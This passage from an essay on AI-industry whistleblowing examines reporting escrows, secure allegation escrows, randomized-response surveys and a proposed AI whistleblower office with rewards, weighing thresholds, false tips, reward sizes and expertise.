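A reporting escrow protects disclosers by ensuring that none of them is the only person to report. A witness deposits a report with a trusted intermediary, who keeps it secret until a set number of people have reported the same wrongdoer and then forwards all the reports to the authorities together. Ayres and Unkovic proposed this in *Information Escrows* (2012), mainly for sexual harassment at universities, but they also discussed whistleblowing.

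An escrow is meant to remove the disadvantage of going first. The first accuser faces most of the retaliation and may find that nobody backs her up. With an escrow, she knows her report will arrive with others or not at all. An escrow also helps people who are unsure whether what they saw was wrong, as the researcher may be in version B, because a match shows that someone else was worried too. Since depositors do not know about one another's reports, investigators have less reason to suspect that later ones are copies.

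Suppose ten people independently witness a safety failure, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it alone. The chance of at least one report is 40%. Now suppose an escrow forwards reports once it has three.

| Chance that each witness deposits a report | Chance of at least three reports | Chance of at least two reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32% | 62% |
| 0.3 | 62% | 85% |

With a threshold of three, the escrow improves on leaving people to report alone only if it raises the probability that each witness is willing to report above about 0.23. It does much better at 0.3 but worse at 0.2, even though 0.2 is four times the probability without the escrow.

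A threshold of two needs a much smaller rise, to about 0.14. Ayres and Unkovic also favoured two. Their simulation relied on informal guesses about how students would behave. In it, an escrow with a threshold of two raised a harasser's chance of being investigated from 27.3% to 31.2%, and nearly three-quarters of the deposited reports went unmatched. With a threshold of three, 97% went unmatched, and an investigation became slightly less likely than with no escrow.

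An escrow that waits for a matching report never releases one from a lone witness, however serious the danger. Ayres and Unkovic would therefore let depositors make a direct complaint at any time. For a model already in public use, it would be sensible to also ask each depositor to choose a date when her report will go to a regulator even without a match.

Matching is also harder for safety failures than for harassment, where every victim can name the same person. One witness might report that a test for biological risks was too short and another that a release was rushed, and the intermediary would have to recognise that both were describing the same problem.

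A dishonest company could exploit the threshold by having managers deposit two false reports about the test, so that the first real witness would complete the set of three. Ayres and Unkovic warn about depositors who use this tactic to uncover other people's reports. The tactic would be much less useful if matched reports went to a regulator instead of the company, because the managers would not see the third report.

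The intermediary could also betray a depositor, or a hacker could steal her report. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* describes a system that splits the intermediary's job among several parties. Until enough reports matched, it would take at least a majority of those parties to read a report or identify its author. The designers built a working prototype.

There is little field evidence on whether escrows work. G²LM|LIC's *Whistleblowing and Worker Wellbeing* describes a trial at 158 garment factories in Bangladesh, some of which had an escrow added to an independent helpline. While the escrow test was still running, Boudreau, González-Torres and Chassang reported in *Demand for Voice & Remedy Among Bangladeshi Garment Workers* that training workers to use the helpline raised calls about non-urgent problems by 44% but did not raise calls about urgent ones. Awareness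 alone may therefore do little to increase reports of the most serious problems.

Another way to protect people is to let them plausibly deny having complained. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, by Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, tested this with phone surveys at a Bangladeshi garment manufacturer, in which the system automatically recorded a random subset of answers as complaints. Reports of physical harassment rose by 290%, from a rate of 1.5%, and reports of sexual harassment rose by 271%, from 1.8%.

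An AI developer could use the same method to ask its staff whether managers had pressed them to cut a safety test short. Suppose the survey changed 20% of "no" answers to "yes", and 28 out of 100 answers were recorded as "yes". The company could work out that about ten people had really answered "yes", but any particular "yes" would have only a 36% chance of being genuine. The method suits a large workforce better than a team of nine, and it can show that a problem exists but not which test to examine.

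### An AI whistleblower office

Beri and Baker propose a central office that would receive and investigate tips about the whole AI industry. California's attorney general and the EU's AI Office already take reports, but Beri and Baker want an office that also pays for them. Their ten recommendations include:

- rewards worth a large percentage of any penalty, as at the SEC;
- penalties large enough to outweigh what a company gains by breaking the law;
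- a ban on retaliation, and witness protection for people who face threats of violence;
- anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform, with strong cybersecurity;
- enough staff and money to process the tips;
- publicity, and an advice service for people unsure whether they have a case.

The advice service may be the most useful of these for an AI employee. A researcher unsure whether a five-day test broke any rule could ask before risking her job, and might learn that she had misunderstood.

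Rewards could attract false reports. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often they succeed. Suppose a company faces a $100 million fine, with a 30% chance of paying it if it breaks the law and a 1% chance if it does not. Obeying the law saves it $29 million in expected fines. If false tips raised the 1% to 20%, obeying would save only $10 million, and the company would have less reason to do so.

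This is a good answer about deterrence, but false tips also waste investigators' time. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and rewarded 47 people. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that 30 to 50 employees review its tips, or two or three per person every working day. Nobody could assess a biological weapons test that quickly. An AI office would probably receive far fewer tips, but each would take much longer to check.

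Another objection is that payment might put off people who would have reported for moral reasons. Fiorin (2021), in *Reporting Peers’ Wrongdoing*, ran a field experiment with 2,040 employees of Afghanistan's education ministry and found that a financial reward can make people less likely to report, because they may find it morally unacceptable to take money for harming a colleague. Beri and Baker acknowledge that the evidence is mixed, but cite a review of experiments which found that rewards make people more likely to report. Reporting a company is also morally easier than reporting a colleague. The office could let disclosers decline the money or give it to charity.

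The rewards may also be too small to persuade an AI researcher. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so a 30% share, the most the SEC pays, would be $300,000. A researcher with $2 million in shares and a 20% chance of losing them would lose $400,000 on average. Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers a higher percentage unless the penalties are large enough. A higher percentage would not help in version B, where the company has broken no law and so would pay no penalty.

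A percentage reward also gives people a reason to wait. A researcher who warns an AI office before a release may prevent the violation and earn nothing, while one who reports it a year later could collect a share of a large fine. The office should therefore pay something for early warnings that turn out to be right, even if they never lead to a penalty.

The hardest problem is expertise. In version A, an official only has to compare the log with the published safety report. In version B, someone has to judge whether five days was enough, which requires understanding the test, the staffing and the early results. People who can do that are expensive. Beri and Baker mention Sam Altman's claim that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The office could borrow specialists from government testing institutes or universities, but many of them will have friends or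 former colleagues at the developers. It would have to check for such ties before showing anyone the report, since only three people could have written it.
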